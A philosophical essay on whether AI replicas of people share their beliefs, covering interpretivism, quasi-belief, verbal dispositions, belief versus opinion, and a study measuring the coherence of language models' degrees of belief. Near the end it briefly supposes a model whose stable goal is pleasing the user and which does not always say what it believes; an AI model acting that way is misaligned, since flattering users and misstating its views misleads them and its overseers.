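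On this approach, the best evidence about Marta's replica would be successful predictions about new conversations. The visitor might hypothesize that the replica believes the pool is safe except after heavy rain, and predict that it will object to a swimming lesson planned for the morning after a storm. Each successful prediction supports the hypothesis, provided that no simpler hypothesis predicts equally well.

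### The quick "yes" and the surroundings

Interpretivism seems to give the quickest route from a match to a shared belief. Suppose the replica behaves exactly as Marta does, in the same surroundings. Whatever interpretation fits her behaviour there will fit the replica's behaviour equally well. If the best interpretation of Marta has her believing that the pool is safe, the best interpretation of the replica does too. The argument needs no list of dispositions and no ruling on which of them are central. On Dennett's view it is especially short, because anyone who can predict Marta from her beliefs can predict the replica from the same beliefs. (Dennett himself had doubts, late in his life, about whether machines of this kind believe anything.)

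The argument is valid, but the replica's surroundings differ from Marta's, since it has only text and she has the river in front of her. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the resulting worry by asking how a system whose only inputs are strings of text, with no perception or feedback from movement, could understand anything about the external world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information. Human writing carries information about the world, so training on it gives a model indirect links to that world. Marta's replica would be connected to the pool through Marta, much like a reader who has never visited the river.

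Indirect links can still affect what a belief is about. Suppose two towns each have a river, a weir and a columnist, and the columnists happen to have published exactly the same words without ever naming their rivers. Replicas trained on the two sets of columns would behave identically. Yet it is natural to say that one has beliefs about the first town's pool and the other about the second's, because the columns came from different riverbanks. If so, behaviour alone does not determine what a replica believes, and an interpreter also has to know where its words came from. Marta's replica passes this test, since its words came from her.

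Davidson gave history even more weight. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of him that talks as he would. He denied that this creature would mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it had not learned the words in the presence of the things they stand for. Marta's replica has a better claim to thought than the swamp creature, because it does not match Marta by accident. But it did not learn its words about rivers in the presence of rivers either, unless reading about them counts as presence.

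For Lewis, such differences matter less. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) discusses Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". The city is London, so we can say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If the name had referred to Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, with no difference in his psychology. Lewis wanted his interpretations to capture only the part "in the head", which would be the same either way. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows, meaning one that starts from what is inside the thinker. Yet Marta's and the replica's beliefs may differ in this narrow sense, because she thinks of the pool as the one she has swum in for thirty years, while the replica can at best think of it as the one described in certain columns. In the ordinary sense, both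 still believe of the same pool that it is safe.

Lewis also came to think that the best interpretation of Karl depends on others of his kind. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as storing a particular number because of what it does in most calculators of that model, and it still counts as storing that number in the defective one, where it does something else. Lewis held that Karl likewise believes whatever the best scheme for his kind assigns to him, even if a different scheme would fit Karl alone better. This complicates the quick "yes", because Marta is a human being and her replica is a language model. If the best scheme for language models in general treats such outputs as predictions of what someone would say, that scheme applies to the replica too, however well a human scheme would fit it.

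Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, that a model's sentences are not about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that outputs have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position, on which a model's names are not connected to human chains of communication but its outputs can still be meaningful and true or false. An interpretivist will reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye that intentions are among the states an interpretation assigns. If the best explanation of the replica's behaviour includes an intention to tell the visitor about the pool, then it has that intention. Interpretivists therefore have independent reasons to reject the premise that language models cannot plausibly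 have the required intentions.

### "I am a professor in Massachusetts"

Charity and literal reading give different interpretations of sentences containing "I". Dennett taught for decades at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Suppose someone asks a replica of him what it does for a living, and it answers, "I am a professor in Massachusetts."

Taken literally, the sentence expresses a false belief that the replica has about itself. On Lewis's account of such beliefs, when Karl thinks "I am a fool", he ascribes to himself the property of being a fool. This differs from believing the proposition that Karl is a fool, because Karl might think that he himself is a fool and Karl isn't, and conclude that he is not Karl. On this account, Dennett and his replica would both ascribe to themselves the property of being a professor in Massachusetts. In that sense they would share the belief, although it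 would be true only of Dennett.

Charity counts against this reading, which would make the replica wrong about its job, its body, its parents, its childhood and what it had for breakfast. For Davidson, errors on this scale would suggest that the interpreter has misunderstood the word "I". Lewis's version is more tolerant because it permits any mistake a reasonable learner would have made from the same evidence. A system that had encountered only one professor's writings might understandably take itself to be the professor. But the base models behind replicas were trained on a huge range of other text, much of it about language models, and a prompted replica has instructions to answer as somebody else. The mistake would therefore be hard to excuse even by Lewis's standard.

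Perhaps the replica's "I" refers to Dennett. When an interpreter translates a minister's announcement as "I will resign", "I" refers to the minister. On this reading, the replica's answer is true of Dennett during his years at Tufts, and most of its remarks about his childhood and career are also true. But if the replica says "I mentioned Tufts earlier in this conversation", the remark is false, because the replica mentioned Tufts and Dennett took no part in the conversation.

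So neither choice makes everything the replica says true. An interpreter could let "I" switch between the two from one sentence to the next, but that conflicts with Generativity, which favours simple, uniform rules. Lewis expected some cases like this, in which no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises are about equally good. There may then be no fact about which compromise is correct.

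On a third reading, the sentence expresses no belief, because the replica is only predicting what Dennett would say. That reading could apply to everything a replica produces, whether or not it contains the word "I".

The replica's actions could help decide between the readings. Suppose it can send emails and someone asks it for a meeting. If it offers to meet in an office on campus without arranging for anybody to be there, it is acting as though it were the professor. If it offers to continue the conversation online, or writes to the professor's department to find out when he is free, it is treating the professor as someone else. Without such evidence, the first-person belief may be indeterminate.

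This indeterminacy need not affect the replica's other beliefs. When several interpretations tie, Lewis suggests as one option crediting Karl with whatever they have in common. Dennett believed that free will is compatible with determinism. If his replica says so too, it can believe this on both the literal reading and the minister's-interpreter reading, since the sentence does not mention the speaker. The replica could therefore share Dennett's philosophy while having no definite belief about who it is.

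### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers treats the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition that a system quasi-believes *p* if its behaviour fits the interpretation that it believes *p*, provided the interpreter uses a suitable scheme. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses this definition only for quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He notes that most philosophers do not think being interpretable in this way is enough for belief.

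The inference about Marta is much easier to accept if it is about quasi-belief. If the replica's behaviour is interpretable in the same way as hers, it quasi-believes that the pool is safe, whatever is going on inside it. But this conclusion is also much weaker, because even a robot vacuum cleaner can have quasi-beliefs. Chalmers admits that they are easy to have, and gives the example of a Roomba with a map, which quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space and quasi-desires to travel across it.

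Congdon thinks the category is too broad to be much use. Even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet talking to a modern model seems different in kind. The low bar seems acceptable to me as long as nobody treats a quasi-belief as an achievement. The Roomba's quasi-beliefs are mostly about floor plans and guide a few movements, while a good replica's would cover rain, sewage, the council and the honesty of the water company, and would bear on each other in conversation. Interpretivists and their critics can agree that the replica's quasi-beliefs are richer and still disagree about whether any amount of richness adds up to belief.

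Congdon's other objection is that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain immediately says the opposite of what it said before, which looks more like a prediction tied to its context than a state of mind. Part of the answer is that Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a quasi-agent narrower than the model, which he identifies with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If a programmer replaces the prompt that makes a model answer as Marta with a villain's prompt, Marta's replica no longer exists, so it has not changed its mind.

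The answer does not cover an instruction given halfway through a conversation. If the visitor told Marta to be a villain, she would laugh and keep recommending the pool. A replica that immediately switched sides would no longer match her, so premise (2) would be false and the inference would fail even if it concerned only quasi-belief.

### Can a character have a mind?

Other interpretivists argue for more than quasi-belief. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that some characters simulated by language models plausibly have real beliefs, desires and intentions. They assume a view like Dennett's for the sake of argument and take no position on whether the characters are conscious.

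The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the lasting companion in a chat window as an illusion. He points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, so no single running copy of the model handles the whole conversation. Keeling and Street reply that this would matter only if the character's mind were inside the model. They think the mind is in the conversation, where earlier exchanges shape later ones whichever machine produces the next reply.

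Not every character has a mind, though. In Keeling and Street's first example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza, a servile bard. Callum can predict the next move well by asking what the Queen wants, which seems to meet Dennett's criterion. But he can predict it equally well by assuming that Roberta wants to keep the game going and has views about how the Queen behaves. This second explanation needs only two minds instead of four, and it still works when Roberta steps out of character to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that an interpretivist should credit the players with minds and not the characters.

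Their second example comes from the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man, Chuck, befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Wilson moves only when something pushes it, and physics completely explains that movement. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, they would have no reason to agree. Two users talking to a language model's character, however, can predict what it will say, see what it says and correct their views in the same direction.

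The character therefore passes the test that Wilson fails, but it might still be like the Queen, with the language model in Roberta's place. Keeling and Street reject this comparison because they do not think the model has a mind with which to pretend. They cite evidence that, outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, models trained as assistants behave much like base models, in ways that beliefs and desires do not help explain. If the model has no mind of its own, attributing one to the character is not redundant. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the evidence is early and a critic could hold that neither the model nor the character has a mind.

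They also set limits. A model told only "You are a pirate" produces pirate clichés, which the instruction alone predicts well enough. A character that a model could simulate but never has is only a potential mind. Marta's replica differs from both because it has a rich set of opinions and is talking with the visitor.

A replica faces a problem that an invented character does not, because Marta already exists and everyone agrees that she has a mind. The visitor could predict the replica by considering what Marta believes and assuming that the machine says what she would say. This explanation needs no second believer, just as the explanation of Callum needed only Roberta. Parsimony seems to favour this explanation as long as the replica only repeats Marta's views.

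The balance changes once Marta and the replica have different information. Suppose the visitor tells the replica about a sewage leak that Marta has not heard of. The replica now advises against swimming, while Marta still recommends the pool. To predict the replica, the visitor has to track what it has learned as well as what Marta thinks. One could still say that it produces what Marta *would* say if she had heard the news, but one would have to keep adding to that description as the replica learns more things that Marta doesn't know. The interpretivist case for a separate believer is therefore strongest where the replica's beliefs have begun to differ from Marta's.

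### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure whether a language model is coherent enough to interpret. In September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder published a direct test, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief.

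The study used three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

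The researchers requested 16 outputs for every case. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The remaining 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used three framings that should be equivalent for someone who maximises expected value. For example, the instructions might be to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, or to consider a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

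The statistical model assumes that behind all 16 outputs lies a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision *j*,

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the language model answers yes, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The number αⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes to that decision in general, and βⱼ reflects how sharply its answer depends on *z*. If αⱼ is 1.4 and βⱼ is 2, for example, a degree of belief of 0.2 gives about a 20% chance of a yes, and 0.5 gives about 80%. The decision's threshold, where yes and no are equally likely, is then at a *z* of about one third. The numerical probability report varies randomly around *z*, which ties *z* to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

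Smolin and Wilder require βⱼ to be positive and allow only simple relationships in which a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. Without such limits, a flexible enough formula could let a single number encode any behaviour. In a separate essay, Wilder explains that predictability alone is not enough for belief, and that any behaviour looks rational if an observer may invent sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to explain it. An account of belief therefore needs some standard of how beliefs ought to guide action. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity serve the same purpose.

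The researchers estimated the α and β values on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the outputs (R²). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures, and scores generally rose with overall capability.

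Other results make it less likely that the strong models' coherence is an artefact of the method. Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible formulas noticeably improved the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate for a framing or domain left out of the fitting, with R² values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For the best models, the numerical probability report alone captured over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were more sensitive to framing, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest model showed little of this sensitivity.

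For an interpretivist, this is good evidence that the strongest current models have stable enough degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions of these kinds. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The "decisions" were also all written answers, and nobody was screened or voted out of a game because of them.

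More importantly for Marta's case, the experiment tests only coherence within a model. A replica could score perfectly and still disagree with Marta by being consistently certain that the pool is deadly. High scores show that the replica may have something to compare with Marta's belief, but not that the two are alike.

### Extending the test to Marta and her replica

One part of the experiment suggests how to make the comparison. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and then continue separately from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case depended on which piece of reasoning it had started from. They then predicted answers that followed one piece of reasoning, using other answers that followed either the same piece or a different one. Answers that followed a different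 piece usually helped, but those that followed the same piece generally worked better, sometimes by a lot.

A researcher could make the same comparison between Marta and her replica instead of the two starting points. The researcher would write, say, a hundred descriptions of the river on different days, giving the recent rainfall, the water level and any reports of pollution. For each day, Marta and the replica would each estimate the probability that the pool is safe and make several decisions, such as whether to recommend a swim to a friend or accept a bet. The researcher would estimate separate α and β values for each, because they could agree about the risk but differ in how cautious they are. The crucial test would be to predict Marta's decisions twice, once from her own probability reports and once from the replica's. If the replica's reports predicted her decisions nearly as well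 as her own did, that would be evidence that the two have similar degrees of belief.

The researcher would also have to compare the degrees of belief directly. Concordance depends only on order, so a replica could rank the hundred days exactly as Marta does while being far more confident about each one.

Two baselines would help in judging the result. The first is Marta's own answers a few weeks later, since no replica should have to agree with her more closely than she agrees with herself. The second is another regular swimmer's answers to the same questions. If that swimmer's answers predicted Marta's decisions as well as the replica's did, the replica might have captured only what local swimmers generally think.

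The human side would need a smaller design than the original, because sixteen questions about each of 500 cases come to 8,000 answers. Marta would get tired and remember her earlier answers, whereas researchers can put each question to a model afresh. But Marta also swims, which the replica can't do, so the researcher could record which days she swims and check whether the replica's reports predict that too. If they did, the replica would be a good guide to what Marta believes, though a weather forecaster who knew her habits might be one as well.

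## Can dispositions to say things be enough for belief?

According to premise (3), verbal dispositions make up enough of a belief's dispositional profile to count as having the belief. If that is true of people as well as machines, anyone with all the right verbal dispositions has the belief, however else they behave. People who sincerely say one thing but live as though another were true are good test cases for this claim.

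### Sincere words, contrary conduct

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case that the races are equally intelligent compelling, and defends it sincerely and vehemently. Yet when she sees a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more if it comes from a black student, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she does for a white applicant. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

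Schwitzgebel treats Juliet's belief in racial equality as in-between. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Someone who wants to play games on a plane can call it stable, but a friend who needs to print a dissertation should not. Similarly, we can say Juliet believes in racial equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but we can fairly tell a black student who is wondering whether to take her class that she doesn't. To describe her carefully, we have to say when she reacts as an egalitarian and when she does not.

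Juliet is a hypothetical case, but real people show the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* cites many studies in which stereotypes affected people's judgments and behaviour relatively independently of the attitudes they reported. People's words and actions can also differ when no prejudice is involved. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work is closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge.

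If verbal dispositions were enough for belief, Juliet would believe in racial equality without qualification, since her arguments for it are complete. So she is a counterexample to premise (3), at least if the premise is about dispositions to affirm and defend a general claim.

Many of her lapses are also verbal. She grades essays, steers class discussions and chats with cashiers. A replica trained only on her published papers would miss these lapses and seem a more consistent egalitarian than she is. A replica with *all* her verbal dispositions would tend to give a typed essay a lower grade on learning that its author was black. Geraldine, the mother who wavers about her son's marijuana smoking, also says conflicting things. Over lunch she can deplore a friend's parenting because of his daughter's drug use, and insist that her own son has no such problem. A complete verbal match would reproduce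 these remarks as well as her admissions, but not the fear she feels when her son comes home late. A verbal replica of Ben would also miss his mistake, which is mostly in which way he drives, and might give the right detour every time.

Unlike Juliet, whose conduct conflicts with her words, a text-only replica has no conduct outside conversation that could conflict with its words. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper discusses a related case from Galen Strawson, the "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel accepts that they believe, because their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour and they still have the right experiences and thoughts. A defender of premise (3) could say that the replica's lack of a body excuses its missing behaviour too.

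That excuse depends on a guess about what the replica would do if it could act. With people, the guess is usually safe. Schwitzgebel observes that many of a person's dispositions change at once when they hear that John has replaced Georgia as head of department. They will take their questions to John, put forms in his box and look for him in the head's office. The cases of Juliet and Ben show that the guess can be wrong even for people, and it is riskier for a system that has only learned to talk.

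### Other verdicts on Juliet

Some philosophers reject the in-between verdict, and some of their alternatives make it much easier for the replica to count as sharing a person's beliefs. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people like Juliet believe what they sincerely judge. They place belief in the part of our mental life that responds to evidence and argument, and Juliet's automatic reactions outside it. Gendler calls the states behind those reactions "aliefs". If they are right, a replica can share Juliet's belief without sharing her reactions to her students. It needs her considered judgments and her readiness to revise them for good reasons, and a visitor can test for both in conversation.

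Schwitzgebel replies that the line between the two parts is artificial. Habits also respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon sets off towards it without thinking. Considered judgments can resist evidence, especially when they are tied to someone's politics.

Contrary to Gendler, David Hunter holds that Juliet believes what her conduct suggests but is alienated from that belief, much as a smoker can disown a craving. If he is right, her lectures are poor evidence of what she believes, and a replica's imitation of them is no better. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that such beliefs shift with context. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't tell us what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Another option, which appeals to those who think the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, is to say that she has both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel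 finds this confusing unless we add in which respects she has each belief, and he thinks adding that amounts to giving his in-between description.

Schwitzgebel's main argument against Zimmerman and Gendler is practical. If sincere judgment settled what we believe, it would be too easy to think well of ourselves. He sincerely says that he values family over work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. Frank Ramsey called beliefs the maps by which we steer. Schwitzgebel concludes that "judgment cannot be sufficient for belief" if we ascribe beliefs to describe how people steer.

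This argument is about creatures who have to act in classrooms, marriages and traffic. A text-only replica acts only in conversation, where its verbal dispositions guide everything it does. One could conclude that these dispositions are enough for the replica to have a belief of its own, but it is harder to conclude that it shares the belief of someone who also acts on that belief on a riverbank.

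### Belief and opinion

Perhaps Marta has two states of mind, and the replica shares only one of them. Ronald de Sousa proposed a distinction of this kind in 1971. Gozzano, in *Rationality, Folk Psychology and the Belief-Opinion Distinction*, describes it as a two-level theory. On the lower level, which we share with animals and infants, belief comes in degrees. Someone who believes *p* to degree *d* believes not-*p* to degree 1 − *d*. Suppose a man holds out a box with a hole in it, asks you to put your hand inside, and promises that no scorpion will sting you. If you hesitate, that shows you believe to some degree that there is a scorpion inside, whether or not you put it into words.

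The upper level is assent, which requires language and is all or nothing. A person who assents to a sentence adds it to the set of sentences they take to be true. De Sousa compared this to placing a bet on its truth, and thought we do it because we want truths and not just probabilities. A person may assent to a sentence even when their degree of belief in it is low. Schwitzgebel lists de Sousa with Rudolf Carnap and Wilfrid Sellars as philosophers tempted by the view that believing is just being disposed to avow, though he doubts that any of them fully accepted it. That view would make premise (3) true by definition.

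Dennett developed the distinction in "How to Change Your Mind", a chapter of his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, using "opinion" for the state that depends on language. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) quotes his example. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reading a newspaper mutters that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett never forgot the sentence, and on a quiz show he would have bet on its truth, without much conviction. He thought this opinion was radically unlike his perceptual beliefs, which he had never put into sentences. According to *if you want my opinion* (2007), Dennett held that our beliefs and desires directly predict what we do apart from speaking, and that opinions are commitments to the truth of sentences. We often form opinions because other people ask what we think.

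The distinction between opinion and belief describes Juliet neatly: she has egalitarian opinions and less egalitarian beliefs. It also suggests a compromise about replicas. Marta's replica would share her opinion that the pool is safe but not her belief, which would explain why it can discuss the pool so well but cannot swim in it. The distinction also allows people to hold opinions they only partly understand. Frankish says he would produce the sentence "Quarks have half-integer spin" if someone asked him for a fact about quarks, though he could explain it only vaguely.

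The compromise is complicated by the fact that an opinion in Dennett's sense is a personal commitment. Schwitzgebel, drawing on Robert Brandom and others, points out that avowing something commits us to regulating our future behaviour. If Marta tells the visitor that the pool is safe, she has to stand by it, defend it or take it back. A replica can do the same within a conversation. But unless its developers have given it a memory, it starts the next conversation with no record of the commitment, only a disposition to make it again.

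Human opinions also affect much more than talk. In Frankish's example, a person accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it. They conclude that they should not eat the crackers, and they act on that conclusion. Frankish calls commitments of this kind "superbeliefs". Marta's opinion that the pool is unsafe after heavy rain may likewise keep her out of it when the water looks inviting. A text-only replica could reach the same conclusion but could not act on it by staying out of a pool. So it shares something like the part of her opinion that she would use to answer a quiz question, and only some of the reasoning that makes the opinion useful to her.

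Ruth Barcan Marcus would have objected to starting from assent. In her 1990 paper on belief, she criticised accounts that explain believing as a relation to sentences. Animals and infants have beliefs but assent to nothing, and even in adults assent is only one of the many acts that can show a belief. Her own account explains belief in terms of acting as if something were so. It does not automatically rule out that the replica has beliefs, because recommending the pool to a visitor is also an act. But someone following Marcus would give the replica's fluency no special weight and would want to know what else it does.

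### The chat game

Frankish disputes the other half of the compromise, that the replica lacks beliefs. He takes Dennett's intentional stance towards ChatGPT 3.5. Borrowing Dennett's example, he asked the model where Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that someone called Sally, who wants to see where her favourite author Balzac was married, should go there. Frankish thinks that we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very stable.)

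Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to the model. When we talk, we want to inform, warn, comfort or persuade. Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a language model would meet by warning somebody. He compares the model to a chess computer, whose moves we predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. He suggests that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", where the aim is to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. These standards come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a contribution should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

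On this account, the model says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes that saying so is a good move, and it believes that because it believes Balzac was married there. It does not assert or advise anything. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires. He also compares them to a penthouse without the lower floors, because they have the machinery of explicit reasoning but none of the basic abilities that let animals solve practical problems.

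Frankish argues that the chat game can't explain people's speech in the same way, because their speech is part of a vast web of other behaviour that a single desire to chat would not predict. Marta, for example, tells the visitor that the pool is safe, and she also checks the water level and calls her grandchildren in when it rises.

Frankish's account supports premise (3), because it lets a system that only talks have beliefs about the world. It gives less support to the claim that a prompted replica shares Marta's beliefs. Frankish allows instructions to change the rules of the game, for instance by asking for fiction. The rules also seem to change when the replica is instructed to answer as Marta would, which brings back the worry that its words reflect a belief about Marta rather than about the pool. A replica fine-tuned on Marta's columns, with no such instruction in its prompt, is closer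 to Frankish's original case.

### When talk is most of the profile

Some beliefs give people little to do except talk and think. Someone who believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers will say so, use it in proofs, reject any claim to have found the largest prime, and look for the mistake in an argument against it. This profile is much richer than the quiz-game version that Moore and Botterill dismissed. *The Dispositional Analysis*, a lecture by the philosopher H. H. Price in the Gifford Archives, explains that the quiz leaves out inference. To act as if a proposition were true is to use it as a premise in practical reasoning, and Price asks why we should count only practical reasoning when we use the propositions we believe as premises in inferences of every kind.

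The requirement to infer and not just assert is demanding even when the belief concerns only words. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she needs to refer to a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. In most circumstances the counterexample would not occur to her, so she would go on affirming the rule. Nearly all the dispositions relevant to this belief are verbal, yet Ellen is still an in-between case, because what she says about Spanish does not fit how she uses it. A replica that affirmed the rule and never broke it would fit the profile for this belief better than she does.

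A defender of premise (3) can therefore argue that saying, inferring and revising make up nearly the whole profile of an abstract belief, and that a text-only system can in principle do all three. The table compares three beliefs by which of their dispositions such a system could have. The first column is based on Schwitzgebel's list for the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and the second on his description of Juliet. The third concerns compatibilism, Dennett's view that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. "Yes" marks a disposition that a text-only replica could have, "partly" one that it could have only in words, and "no" one that requires a body. "If conscious" marks dispositions to have experiences.

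| There is beer in the fridge | All races are equally intelligent | Free will is compatible with determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Say so when someone asks: yes | Argue for it in a debate: yes | Say so when someone asks: yes |
| Conclude that there is beer in the house: yes | Object to a racist remark: yes | Explain what kind of freedom is meant: yes |
| Leave beer off the shopping list: yes | Look for other causes of a gap in exam results: yes | Find the weak step in an argument against it: yes |
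| Offer a beer to a thirsty guest: partly | Grade typed essays without regard to race: yes | Conclude that proof of determinism would not by itself end responsibility: yes |
| Go to the fridge when one wants a beer: no | Assess job applicants fairly: partly | Reject "my brain made me do it" as an automatic excuse: yes |
| Search behind the milk if no beer is visible: no | Call on students evenly in class: no | Amend the view when an objection succeeds: yes |
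| Say silently to oneself that there is beer: if conscious | Have black students look as bright as others on the first day: if conscious | Go on holding friends responsible for what they do: partly |
| Feel surprise on finding none: if conscious | Feel shock at a racist joke: if conscious | Feel untroubled by evidence for determinism: if conscious |

The replica could fully have three of the eight dispositions for the belief about beer, four for racial equality and six for compatibilism. A different list of dispositions would give different totals, and how central the missing dispositions are matters more. Going to the fridge is fairly central to believing that there is beer in it. But someone who argued well for compatibilism for forty years would still be a compatibilist even if they felt a chill whenever they read about determinism.

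Racial equality is the most difficult of the three cases. It is an abstract claim that Juliet can defend entirely in words, but we care whether she believes it mostly because of how she treats other people. If a historian of ideas asks whether Juliet's replica shares her egalitarianism, the replica's arguments may be enough to answer. A school that wants to use the replica to grade essays also needs to test how it grades.

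Even a belief in compatibilism can affect what someone does as well as what they say. A juror who holds it may vote differently from one who thinks that determinism excuses everybody. Dennett's replica lacks these practical dispositions, but they are a small part of the profile. On a dispositional account that does not require consciousness, it seems to me that there is a strong case that a well-matched replica could share Dennett's view of free will, and a much weaker case that it could share his belief about what was in his fridge.

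### Tools and bodies

The "no" entries apply only while the replica is limited to text, since a replica with a robotic limb could get the beer. Goldstein and Levinstein call this problem "fragile" in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, because engineers have already connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, which combined a language model with a robotic limb, could pick out a bag of potato chips from other objects when a user asked it to fetch the bag.

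A body would not supply all the missing dispositions. Joe is disposed to go to the fridge *when he wants a beer*, but a robot has no use for one, so it could fetch beer for a guest all evening without having this disposition. Frankish's point about desires matters here as much as the lack of limbs. Marta's replica could wade into the pool in a waterproof body, but unless it had something to lose by drowning, its wading would not show the same trust in the water as hers.

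Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that action requires a body. Much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person whose whole life consisted of text could not have beliefs and desires. They point to experiments in which language models play economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had played the other role.

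Coding agents, which are language models with access to files, editors and web browsers, provide better evidence. They divide a task into steps, write and test code, and change their approach when a plan fails. We naturally explain this by saying that an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. With similar tools, Marta's replica could also book a swimming lesson at the pool it recommends, check the rainfall on the morning of the lesson and cancel if there had been a storm. Frankish's single desire to chat would not predict the cancellation very well, so we would have more reason to ascribe other desires to the replica. Software tools would also change several "partly" entries in the table, such as the one for assessing job applicants, to "yes". They would hardly affect the column for compatibilism, which was nearly complete without them.

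Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to credit agents with beliefs and desires, for three reasons. An agent's goals come from a user's instructions. Many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up lasting beliefs. And their dispositions come from several sources, including training and prompts, with no clear priority among them. But people also take on goals at their employer's request, and the second reason does not apply to agents that keep records between sessions. The third reason seems more serious, because dispositions from such different sources may not together fit the profile of any one belief.

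Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the greatest threat. If slightly rewording a request makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to a single end. One reply, similar to Chalmers's, is that each session creates a separate agent. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. The second reply would preserve the claim that the model has beliefs but undermine premise (3), since what the model says would no longer reliably show what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models' plans are.

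Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that chatbots are complete cognitive agents, and that it is a fallacy to treat performance failures like these as evidence that a system has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and walk away mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This is a fair point about whether a system has a mind, but it helps less with whether the system has a particular belief, at least for a dispositionalist. A child who says that the stove is hot and keeps reaching for it has a mind, but does not clearly believe that the stove is hot.

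### Do models' choices fit what they say?

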